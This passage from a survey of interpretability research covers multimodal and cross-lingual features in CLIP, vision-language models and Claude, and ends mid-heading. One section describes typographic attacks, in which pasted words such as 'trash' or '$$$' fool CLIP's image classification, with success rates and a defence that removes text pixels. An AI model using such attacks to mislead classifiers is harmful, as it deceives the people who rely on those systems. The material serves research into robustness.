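Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, mainly the mid-sized RN50x4. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image. The researchers used several methods to work out what each neuron in the layer responded to.

Feature visualisation starts with an image and repeatedly changes its pixels to increase one neuron's activation, producing a synthetic picture of what activates the neuron most. A neuron that responds to several kinds of image tends to produce a jumble, so the researchers developed a version that steers the picture towards a theme, such as faces, logos or written text. They also collected the real images and the pictures of English words that activated each neuron most strongly.

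The images that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading, because a neuron might respond most strongly to spiders but moderately to many other things. For a few neurons, the researchers therefore sampled images across the full range of activation and sorted them by hand into categories, without seeing how strongly each image had activated the neuron. They then estimated how likely an image at each activation level was to belong to each category.

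The researchers applied this method to a neuron for Donald Trump, using about 650 images. More than 90% of the images that produced activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model that the researchers found. Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own.

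CLIP's spider unit, known as the Spider-Man neuron, responds to drawings as well as photographs, and to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films. Goh and colleagues compare it with a face detector from an older vision network, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

Region neurons respond to a place's name, flag, buildings, clothing and wildlife, and often to its location on an unlabelled world map. By a fairly conservative count, they make up about 4% of the neurons in the layer. In a study of over 400 images, one Africa neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, while its medium-strength responses were mostly to people's ethnicity.

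Dozens of other neurons respond to emotions. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy", and a surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to startled faces that are mostly hidden. CLIP represents some other emotions by combining neurons. Boredom, for example, is roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy".

The researchers checked 50 neurons and judged 76% of them interpretable, while 18% responded to several unrelated things and 6% remained unexplained. They were wary of the name "concept neuron" and preferred to think of these units as visual counterparts of the topic features found in text models, since a neuron for Barack Obama also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama.

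### Text as pixels

All these neurons are in the image encoder. When the Spider-Man neuron responds to the word "spider", it is responding to an image of the written word, and the text encoder is not involved. The neurons therefore receive only visual input, like the human concept cells tested with pictures and printed names.

Goh and colleagues deliberately focused on the image encoder. Training pushes the two encoders to produce similar outputs for matching images and captions, so they didn't find that alignment surprising. They were more surprised that the image encoder had learned to read text in images. They suggest that it had to become abstract because the text encoder already was. Captions describe topics such as holidays, nations and moods, and an encoder that detected only shapes and textures could not match images to them.

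One experiment did connect the neurons to the text encoder. The researchers ran the image encoder on a blank image and raised the activation of a single emotion neuron. The blank image then became a better match for a sentence such as "I feel jealous". This is stronger evidence than a list of images that activate the neuron, because it shows that the neuron influences the model's output. The experiment doesn't test whether the model needs the neuron, which would require ablating it.

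### Typographic attacks

The neurons' response to writing makes CLIP easy to fool. In a typographic attack, someone adds a misleading word to a picture and the model classifies the picture by that word. OpenAI gives the example of a finance neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a photo of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

To measure this, Goh and colleagues pasted a word in the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They counted an attack as successful when the model's top answer changed to the target category. Before the attacks, the model classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly.

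| Text added | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

They found some of these words by looking at what individual neurons responded to, which supports the idea that the neurons are involved. Handwritten labels on real objects also made CLIP misclassify the objects.

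Later work has found the same weakness across many models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by 26% on average under such attacks. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), removing the pixels containing the text reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.6%.

### Shared meaning or learned association

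These results could mean that the image encoder represents the meaning that a spider and the word "spider" have in common, or that it has learned to associate certain letter shapes with certain objects. A training image with "spider" written on it probably had a caption about spiders, so the encoder could reduce its loss by connecting both the letters and the animal to the same neuron, without representing the letters as a word.

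The attacks fit either reading. A person who has the concept of a pizza knows that a Chihuahua with "pizza" written on it is still a dog, and CLIP's answers show no sign of distinguishing an object from the word written on it. But written words interfere with human judgments too. In the Stroop effect, people are slower and less accurate at naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP also makes many errors on this test, though unlike a person it cannot take more time to compensate.

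CLIP's responses to images containing only text are more informative. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP images of words, subtracted the average response to a word, and looked for the words with the most similar activations. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible", which are related in meaning but look different. The neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". Those of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Lightbox".

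Some neurons mix meaning and spelling in the same way. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. An angel neuron also responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Resemblances between words seem to have linked subjects with little else in common. The association reading predicts such mistakes, unlike the shared-meaning reading.

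CLIP's limited reading ability is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its training captions were mostly in English, though a positivity neuron responds to "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias" as well as "Thank You". Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP understood a word in a non-Latin script, although it could recognise writing as Arabic or Chinese and activate the matching region neuron. Human readers also have to learn what written shapes mean, so being unable to read Chinese doesn't prove that someone lacks concepts.

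Research on CLIP suggests that it reads text and recognises objects through partly separate internal pathways. *Not What You Asked For* describes work that traced the effect of written text to specialised attention heads (parallel units of the attention mechanism) in the later layers of the image encoder. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) credits Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau with showing in 2022 that visual and lexical processing could be separated.

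The separation seems to persist to the end of the network. *Dyslexify* (2025) overlaid the name of a wrong category on each picture, then trained a simple classifier to recover the written word from the image encoder's final layer. The classifier was more than 99% accurate in every model tested. If the final layer represented only that an image involved both "dog" and "cat", the classifier could not tell a dog labelled "cat" from a cat labelled "dog". The final layer must therefore contain some information about which one was written, though this might simply be that writing is represented more strongly than objects are.

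Overall, the evidence suggests that words and objects came to activate the same neurons through learned association. But such a neuron affects the model's answer in much the same way whether a word or an object activated it. A shared symbol would do this, among other things, but we would also expect it from a node that merely links pictures to written names.

### The modality gap

Typed captions provide a real second modality, because they enter CLIP through a different encoder. If the two encoders shared a code, we might expect a picture and its caption to land in nearly the same place. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that they do not. Images and captions occupy completely separate regions of the embedding space, a pattern they named the modality gap. The gap is the vector between the two average embeddings,

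$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i,$$

and for 5,000 image-caption pairs its length was 0.82, in a space where every embedding has length 1. They found similar gaps in models of video, medical images and protein sequences.

Part of the explanation is that even before training, a deep network maps very different inputs to nearly the same direction. In one untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. Each set of random starting weights produces a different narrow cone of embeddings, so the embeddings of two encoders start far apart even if both receive the same data.

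Liang and colleagues then tested whether the starting point alone explained the gap. They trained one model from scratch in the usual way, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In a second model, they first rotated the text embeddings to remove almost all of the gap, and training widened it again from 0.04 to 0.75. The contrastive loss therefore also contributes to the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap still appears when the other suggested causes are absent, and proposes calling it a "contrastive gap".

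*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) tests for the gap without using language. Two image encoders started with identical weights and received differently distorted versions of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated immediately and ended up 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder had produced an embedding. At higher temperatures, the gap nearly vanished and the classifier did no better than chance.

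Their explanation is that the model can't match every pair correctly, and at a low temperature each mistake is heavily penalized. It can reduce the penalty by making all the similarities nearly equal, so that no mistake is large, for example by packing one encoder's embeddings into a tight cluster away from the other's. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including too little training and captions that omit much of what an image shows. These may affect the size of the gap in real models, but the digits experiment shows that a gap can arise without any difference in modality.

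Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain why so large a gap does so little harm. They prove that, under certain conditions, training leaves the gap at right angles to all the variation within each set of embeddings. If $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average image and caption embeddings, the squared distance between image $i$ and caption $j$ is then

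$$\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2=\lVert (x_i-\mu_x)-(y_j-\mu_y)\rVert^2+\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which caption is closest to an image. When Chowers and colleagues moved one set of embeddings towards the other, accuracy stayed the same, and the models became less likely to change their answers when the embeddings were slightly disturbed. The gap may matter more for other uses. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single consequence across all tasks.

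A constant offset of this kind works like a label for an embedding's source, so it is poor evidence that pictures and captions are represented in different formats. A similar offset can also arise between two image encoders.

Mager and colleagues also came close to removing the tag. They continued training CLIP with a loss that compares each embedding with wrong examples from its own encoder as well as from the other one. In the version with the most mixing, the gap was 0.05, compared with 0.88 under the ordinary loss. A classifier's accuracy at telling images from captions fell from 99.98% to 54%, close to guessing. The model still put the right caption first for 75.2% of images, compared with 75.8% before, so CLIP does not need the tag to match pictures with captions. The heavy mixing lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 51.9% to 46.3%, although a much lighter version raised it to 54%.

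### Do the two encoders share features?

Even without a constant offset, the encoders might represent spiders along different directions. Researchers have looked for shared directions by training sparse autoencoders on the embeddings from both encoders. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces*, did this for CLIP and three related models. They gave each feature a modality score,

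$$\frac{\text{average activation on images}}{\text{average activation on images}+\text{average activation on text}},$$

which is 1 for a feature that responds only to images, 0 for one that responds only to text, and about 0.5 for one that responds equally to both. Almost all the features scored near 0 or 1.

This result is weaker evidence against a shared code than it appears, because many of the features' directions were nearly at right angles to the directions that separate images from text. Those features were therefore not simply detecting whether the input was an image or text. Papadimitriou and colleagues also found what they call bridges, which are pairs of an image feature and a text feature that pointed in similar directions and were active for matching inputs. A bridge could let CLIP match a photo of a spider with a caption about one without a single feature that responds to both.

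Two papers from 2026 disagree about why the features split. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, attribute much of the split to the sparse autoencoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct each embedding, not to use the same feature for a picture and its caption. When they added a penalty that favours shared features for matching pairs, they found more features that respond to both. They also prove that any split dictionary can be extended into one in which every matching pair shares some activity. However, their proof allows one extra dictionary entry for every pair, so it does not show that a compact set of shared concepts exists.

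*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also found that the result depends on the method. Its autoencoder explains each embedding in steps. For a picture of a zebra and a sentence about one, the early steps may use separate features for image and text, while later steps use the same zebra feature for both.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the split between image and text features reflects a real difference in the embeddings. They trained separate autoencoders on images and captions, then picked the feature in each that best identified a given category, such as a kind of animal or vehicle. Across 65 categories, the average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Pairs of features from two image autoencoders, or from two text autoencoders, were closer, so training noise alone does not explain the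 difference. On this account, merging an image feature and a text feature makes the reconstruction less accurate.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the constant-offset account, in which pictures and captions line up exactly once the offset is removed. But Chowers and colleagues prove that version only under idealised conditions, and Lee and colleagues show that a sizeable gap implies some difference in direction. The safest conclusion is that ordinary CLIP aligns its two encoders well enough to match pictures with captions, but usually doesn't give a subject the same direction in both.

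A model can be trained to share features between images and text. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) replaced CLIP's embeddings with much longer ones of 55,296 numbers and set every negative value to zero. In the version they studied most closely, fewer than 1% of the numbers were active for a typical input. Most features responded to both images and typed text, and the words and images that activated a feature most strongly usually had the same subject. The model scored 77.0% on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison.

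Qin and colleagues also saved copies of the model during training. After 1% of training, most features already responded to inputs to both encoders, so they did not start out separate and merge later. What a feature responded to could still change. One feature first responded to red fruits and various creatures, then narrowed to rose hips, and finally responded mainly to the dog rose, the plant that bears them.

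The design makes this sharing almost unavoidable. When embeddings cannot contain negative numbers, the dot product of an image and a caption is positive only if they share active features. The model therefore has to use common features to match pairs, whereas ordinary CLIP can match them using directions that are only close together. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings from the sparse models do not carry over directly to existing versions of CLIP.

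## Images inside models first trained on text

CLIP learned from pictures and captions together, so its shared features may exist only because the task rewarded them. A language model trained only on text allows a stronger test. If researchers give it pictures without changing its weights, any feature that responds to both a photograph of a spider and the word "spider" must have formed from text alone.

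Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and produce text, often have a similar design. A vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each into a vector. An adapter, usually a much smaller network, converts these into vectors of the length that the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then processes them alongside the words of the prompt. Researchers can test most clearly whether features learned from text also respond to pictures when they freeze the encoder and the language model, so that only the adapter's weights change. For many current models, developers also train the language model on pictures, which can alter its features or add new ones.

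### Joining frozen models with a linear map

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used about the simplest adapter possible. It multiplies each vector $v$ from the encoder by a matrix of learned weights,

$$p = Wv,$$

and passes the result $p$ to the language model. (Such layers often add a constant vector too.) The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Merullo and colleagues trained only the matrix, by having the combined system write captions for pictures.

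"Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space" compared three image encoders with different exposure to language. BEIT was trained to predict hidden parts of images, without any text. NFRN50 was trained to sort photographs into categories from WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. CLIP was trained on images with full captions. A copy of NFRN50 with random weights served as a control.

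| Encoder | Exposure to language | Caption score | Animals named correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFRN50, random weights | None | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | None | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50 | Category labels | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | Captions | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

The caption score is higher when a caption shares informative words with captions written by people. The questions are a weak test, since GPT-J got 37.0% of them right without a picture and did worse with pictures encoded by BEIT.

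When the system with BEIT named the wrong animal, its most common wrong answer shared, on average, 62% of the correct animal's listed properties, such as claws or stripes. The figure was 68% with NFRN50 and 59% with CLIP. BEIT therefore gave GPT-J information about roughly what kind of animal was in the picture, but often not enough to name it.

The main obstacle was probably BEIT's own vectors rather than the linear map. Merullo and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the encoders' vectors and found that BEIT generally separated fine categories less well than NFRN50 and CLIP. Its vectors grouped animals by traits such as habitat and flippers, whereas the other two encoders' vectors grouped them by species. After further training on category labels, BEIT's caption score rose to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. An encoder therefore seems to need some help from language, though not captions,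 to distinguish categories that have different names. The structure shared by vision alone and text alone is coarser than a vocabulary of concepts like SQUIRREL and RABBIT.

### How GPT-J turns a picture into words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, examined the internals of the BEIT and GPT-J pairing. They compared the setup to William Molyneux's 1688 question to Locke about whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. Immediate recognition would suggest amodal representations. People whose sight is restored by surgery fail at first, but learn to match sight with touch within days. In the artificial version, BEIT had never processed text, GPT-J had never processed an image, and only the linear layer had learned from both.

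Schwettmann and colleagues first tested whether the linear layer translates images into words. For each visual token, they found the five words or word pieces in GPT-J's vocabulary whose vectors were most similar. One patch of a snowboarding picture gave "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". Across 1,000 images, an automatic score for how well words fit a picture averaged 19.17 for the visual tokens, 19.22 for random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human captions.

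They then searched for neurons inside GPT-J that contributed to the caption. Each of its 28 layers contains 16,384 neurons of the kind they studied. For neuron $k$ and caption word $c$, they computed an attribution score,

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}.$$

Here $Z_k$ is the neuron's value while GPT-J processes the picture, before the neuron applies its activation function, and $y_c$ is the score GPT-J gives $c$ as the next word. The derivative measures how much $y_c$ would change if $Z_k$ changed slightly. If $Z_k$ is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the attribution score is their product, 0.6, which roughly estimates how far the word's score would fall if $Z_k$ were 0. One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every neuron.

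When active, each of these neurons adds a fixed vector to the model's running activations. Applying GPT-J's output layer to that vector gives the words the neuron makes more likely. A neuron in layer 14 that responds to horses in pictures promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mainly recognisable English words. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10, so the translation seems to happen inside the language model.

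An ablation experiment tested whether the captions depended on these neurons. Switching off the 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the original word by 80% on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons from the same layers had little effect and left all four captions below unchanged.

| Original caption | Top 100 neurons off | Top 6,400 neurons off |
|---|---|---|
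| a dog with a cat | a lion and a zebra | a tiger |
| a man surfing on a wave | a man in a kayak on a lake | a girl in the water |
| a man and his horse | the soldiers on the road | the soldiers |
| a cake with a message written on it | unchanged | the day |

The horse's caption no longer mentions a horse, while the dog and cat captions name other animals instead. A caption can therefore lose its subject but keep the broader category, as also happens when BEIT makes errors. The number of neurons involved suggests that GPT-J represents a subject with many neurons and has no single neuron for HORSE.

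Since GPT-J's weights were frozen, these neurons presumably already had some use in processing text. But Schwettmann and colleagues measured the damage only in captions of pictures. A closer parallel to semantic dementia would require also testing whether GPT-J could still handle written sentences about horses. Without that test, we can't rule out that the neurons merely convert pictures to words, which a system could do without having amodal concepts.

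### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024 Anthropic reported features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to pictures of a thing and to its name in many languages. The best known responds to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to discussions of it in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek. Researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, which they trained on activations from a middle layer using text alone, so nothing in the autoencoder's training favoured features that also respond to pictures.

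However, Claude 3 Sonnet could already process images, so the feature may have formed from both text and images. The result shows that a feature found using text also activates on images, but unlike the GPT-J experiments, it does not show that text was enough to produce the feature.

When Anthropic turned the feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but it doesn't test whether the model relies on the feature to recognise the bridge in a photograph. The feature's name, like those of CLIP's neurons, describes only its strongest responses. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge.

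### Where picture and text features meet

Researchers have since tried to find the layer at which visual tokens start to resemble text. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2B, with a linear adapter. They applied sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma's text activations to the visual tokens. In early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed the tokens poorly and needed too many features. Around layer 18 of 26, the reconstructions improved and the most active features began to match what was in the picture.

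*Encoded but Unused* (2026) describes a similar pattern using the logit lens, a method that applies a model's output layer to activations from earlier layers. Visual tokens from a picture of a plate gave "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. In *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025), human raters judged that more features in LLaVA-NeXT's later layers than in its earlier ones had the same meaning for pictures and text.

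But the answer depends heavily on what researchers compare the visual tokens with. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared them with words in context, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", using about 3 million captions and vectors from several layers. GPT-5 then judged whether the nearest words described the image patch. Across 15 vision-language models and all the layers studied, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with this method. The figure was 32% when the tokens were compared with the input vocabulary, as Schwettmann and colleagues had done, and 24% with the logit lens.

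Even at the input, visual tokens were most similar to text from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16. This helps explain why Venhoff and colleagues found a mismatch in early layers, since they compared visual tokens only with text at the same layer. A word takes on its meaning in context over several layers, whereas a picture has already been processed by an encoder when it enters the model. The finding also weakens the argument that the linear layer does no translating. Krojer and colleagues got readable tokens even with linear adapters, and with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. They did not test BEIT with GPT-J, though, so that pairing may be different.

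Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, took the activation vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3, then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its activations pointed in the same direction. If another model could recognise Jupiter in the result, the word's vector must have contained usable visual information. Given a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons in images made from layer 1, but almost none of the famous people. These figures are a lower bound, because the search for an image might fail even when the vector contains visual information.

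Wybitul and colleagues subtracted an average from the word vectors and a baseline from the image vectors before comparing them. This removes much of any constant offset between the two, such as CLIP's modality gap, and may be one reason they found agreement so early. Gemma 3 had also been trained on images. Some of the test images showed writing instead of the object, so part of the agreement may come from reading that text, as it does in CLIP.

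All of these measurements are correlational. They show that visual tokens resemble text activations, or that one can be made to resemble the other, but the model might not use the resemblance.

### Changing what the model processes

Interventions give more mixed evidence. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) made visual tokens skip layers of several vision-language models. The models kept more than 90% of the benefit of having the image when visual tokens skipped the first six layers, but lost all of it when they skipped about half of the network. Performance collapsed when text skipped only a few early layers. The researchers also blocked information from passing from visual tokens to words, and again the middle layers mattered most.

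Their training experiment points to the same location. Training only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B to handle pictures gave 98.9% of the performance of training every layer, compared with 93.7% for training only the other layers. These tests are causal, but they show only where the model combines pictures with text, and it could represent the two in different formats within the same layers. Palacios and colleagues also found that pictures and equivalent captions have similar neighbours in the middle layers, which is correlational evidence that the model arranges them alike.

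Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, place the merging of images and text later. In the 18-layer PaliGemma, they patched activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. Patching visual tokens barely changed the output, with an average divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 for text tokens. They conclude that visual representations stay much the same until the model retrieves them near the end. But the result would look similar if the last layers made little use of the visual tokens. Rajaram and colleagues found something like this in LLaVA-NeXT, where erasing all the visual tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. Patching text also overwrites the position from which the model predicts its next word, so its large effect is unsurprising.

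A more direct test of a shared code is whether a direction taken from text can change what the model reports about a picture. Rajaram and colleagues computed the difference between average activations for two categories of picture and added it to the visual tokens. Steering a picture of hay bales towards "pizza" in this way made the model describe a picnic. Directions derived from the category names worked no better than random ones. They suggest that text features become prominent in visual tokens only after the model has stopped using those tokens.

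Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, made text directions work on images by adding a training penalty that pushed the adapter to produce visual tokens a text-trained autoencoder could reconstruct. In a picture of a cat on a sofa, adding the text direction for "dog" to the patches showing the cat made the model describe a dog on a sofa. With DINOv2 as the encoder, 13 of 100 such replacements failed with the penalty, compared with 97 of 100 without it. Removing an object failed 4 times with the penalty and 88 times without it. On their own, visual tokens did not come to fit the text features of Llama-3.1-8B at any layer, although they eventually did in Gemma.

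A language model can use one direction for both a word and a picture, but ordinary training often doesn't produce this. This doesn't rule out shared features in later layers, where information from the picture has already moved into the text positions. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) provides some causal evidence of shared machinery. Ablating neurons that language models and vision-language models both use for reasoning reduced three vision-language models' scores on a visual mathematics test to zero, while random ablations did much less harm. But neurons that support reasoning in general could have this effect without representing any particular subject.

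### What a linear map preserves

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a linear map in the loose sense that allows an added constant. It keeps temperatures in order and keeps equal differences equal, but the numbers on the two scales remain different. Maps between activation spaces preserve some relations in the same way. If the step from a picture of a cat to one of a kitten equals the step from a dog to a puppy, then

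$$v_{\text{kitten}}-v_{\text{cat}}=v_{\text{puppy}}-v_{\text{dog}}$$

implies that the mapped steps are also equal. Distances and angles can change, and the map can discard some distinctions altogether.

Merullo and colleagues hypothesised that text and image models represent concepts equivalently, up to a linear transformation. Their results support the weaker claim that an image encoder's output contains structure GPT-J can use after a linear transformation. The matrix that mapped image vectors into GPT-J had millions of weights and was trained on captioned pictures, so it was fitted to the correspondence it was meant to reveal. The control using an encoder with random weights shows that this fitting was not enough and that the encoder had to supply useful structure. But GPT-J then processed the mapped vectors through 28 nonlinear layers, so it could produce good captions even if the two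 models' spaces were organised quite differently.

Much of what an adapter passes on may also be useless to the language model. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) sorted the directions in adapters' outputs into those aligned with text and those specific to images. In one model, removing 53 image-specific directions, which carried 71% of the variation, reduced prediction error by 11.1%. A linear map can therefore succeed even if much of what the encoder represents is of no use to the language model.

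Even a perfect match would not show that images and text share a format, because two different codes can preserve the same relations between items. For the same reason, alignment between separately trained models cannot by itself establish a common format. And if pictures are converted into the language model's own code, that code was learned from written text, which is itself a modality. A person who silently describes a photograph in words has put it into a linguistic format, not necessarily an amodal one. To count as amodal, the language model's features would at least have to be independent of the particular words and languages in which it learned them.

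## Features shared across languages and scripts

A model trained on many languages could store information about spiders separately for each language, or once for all of them. Researchers have looked for shared features in grammar, in the task of naming a word's opposite, and in a language written in two alphabets.

### Grammar in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, for features that represent grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. More than 90% of Llama-3-8B's training text was English, while Aya-23-8B was built for 23 languages.

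The researchers first trained a simple classifier for each concept in each language, such as plurals in German, to detect the concept from activations in a model's middle layer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, using mostly English text, and estimated how much each of the autoencoder's features influenced each classifier. They kept the 32 most influential features for each classifier.

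To compare two languages, they used a measure called intersection over union, or Jaccard similarity. For two sets of features $A$ and $B$,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The top line counts the features in both sets, and the bottom line counts the features in at least one. Suppose one sentence activates features 1 to 6 and another activates features 3 to 7. They have four features in common and seven between them, so $J = 4/7$, or about 0.57. The score is lower than the share of each set that overlaps. If both sets are the same size, that share is

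$$\frac{2J}{1+J},$$

so a score of 0.5 means that two-thirds of each set also appears in the other.

For some concepts, the overlap between languages reached 50%, or about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The sets for different concepts, such as past tense and plural number, overlapped by only 13.9% on average. Masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both in a single word, like the French "il". Llama and Aya had similar amounts of sharing for most concepts, so a model doesn't seem to need a balanced mix of languages to develop shared features.

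The result was clearer when the researchers ablated, or switched off, every feature that was influential in at least two languages. The average accuracy of Llama's classifiers fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features still lowered accuracy to 64%.

But the classifiers are not part of the model, so they show that the shared features contain the information, not that Llama uses it. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong influence on a classifier had little effect on the model's output, so they also edited features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Increasing a single past-tense feature, for instance, could make the model translate a present-tense sentence into the past tense. Such edits often worked and rarely disturbed other grammatical concepts.

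Some concepts required editing more than one feature. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the edits, often to values far above those that occur naturally, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

Grammatical gender is also a weak test of whether a feature represents a concept. The word for "table" is feminine in French ("la table") and masculine in German ("der Tisch"), so a feature for masculine nouns in both languages would respond only to the German word, which means it tracks a grammatical category rather than a property of tables. Number and tense are better tests because they change what a sentence means.

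Negation changes meaning even more, and languages express it in different ways. English has "not", while French puts "ne" and "pas" on either side of the verb. Brinkmann and colleagues found only weak sharing for negation and did not test it causally. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, did so in six models. They took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained a negation, and averaged the difference in activations:

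$$d=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left(h_i^{\text{negative}}-h_i^{\text{positive}}\right).$$

Adding a multiple of $d$ while a model reads a sentence should add negation to the model's translation, and subtracting it should remove negation. A direction computed from English sentences added negation in 48–100% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and removed it in 77–99%. Random directions almost never worked. In the three models for which the researchers had sparse autoencoders, one feature was enough to control negation across languages.

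The direction does more than insert or delete the word "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a Chinese negative with a word such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

### The opposite of small

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how shared features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave the model the unfinished sentence `The opposite of "small" is "` in English, French and Chinese. It completed each version with that language's word for "large".

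The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce what the model's neurons compute, using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then removed weak connections and manually grouped features with related meanings to produce a simplified graph of these contributions.

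The diagrams for the three languages were very similar. The word "small", "petit" or "小" activates features for small size, and the word for "opposite" activates features for antonyms. Together these activate features for largeness, which are also common to the three languages. Other features track the language of the text. One group, for example, responds to an opening quotation mark in French. The language features and the largeness features together determine the output word.

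Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three diagrams. A feature can therefore be active in every language but contribute much more to the answer in some than in others.

The diagrams describe the transcoder's approximation of Claude, so the researchers checked them by changing features in Claude itself. They separately replaced the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the output language.

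| Part replaced | Replacement | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Features for heat from an English prompt about "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | Features that indicate a different language | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

Features taken from an English sentence had the same effect in a French or Chinese one, and changing one part left the other two intact. But the synonym features began to change the answer only at about four times their normal activation, and the researchers set them to six times.

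The method also misses an important step, because the antonym features seem to work partly by changing where the model's attention goes, and the transcoder does not model attention. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The antonym example therefore shows that Claude can work this way, but not how often it does.

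They conclude that Claude, in a sense, translates concepts into a "universal mental language", although English is still something of a default for its output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a kind of universal "language of thought". The term is Fodor's, but his hypothesis also requires rules for combining the shared concepts.

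### Where sharing occurs and how it grows

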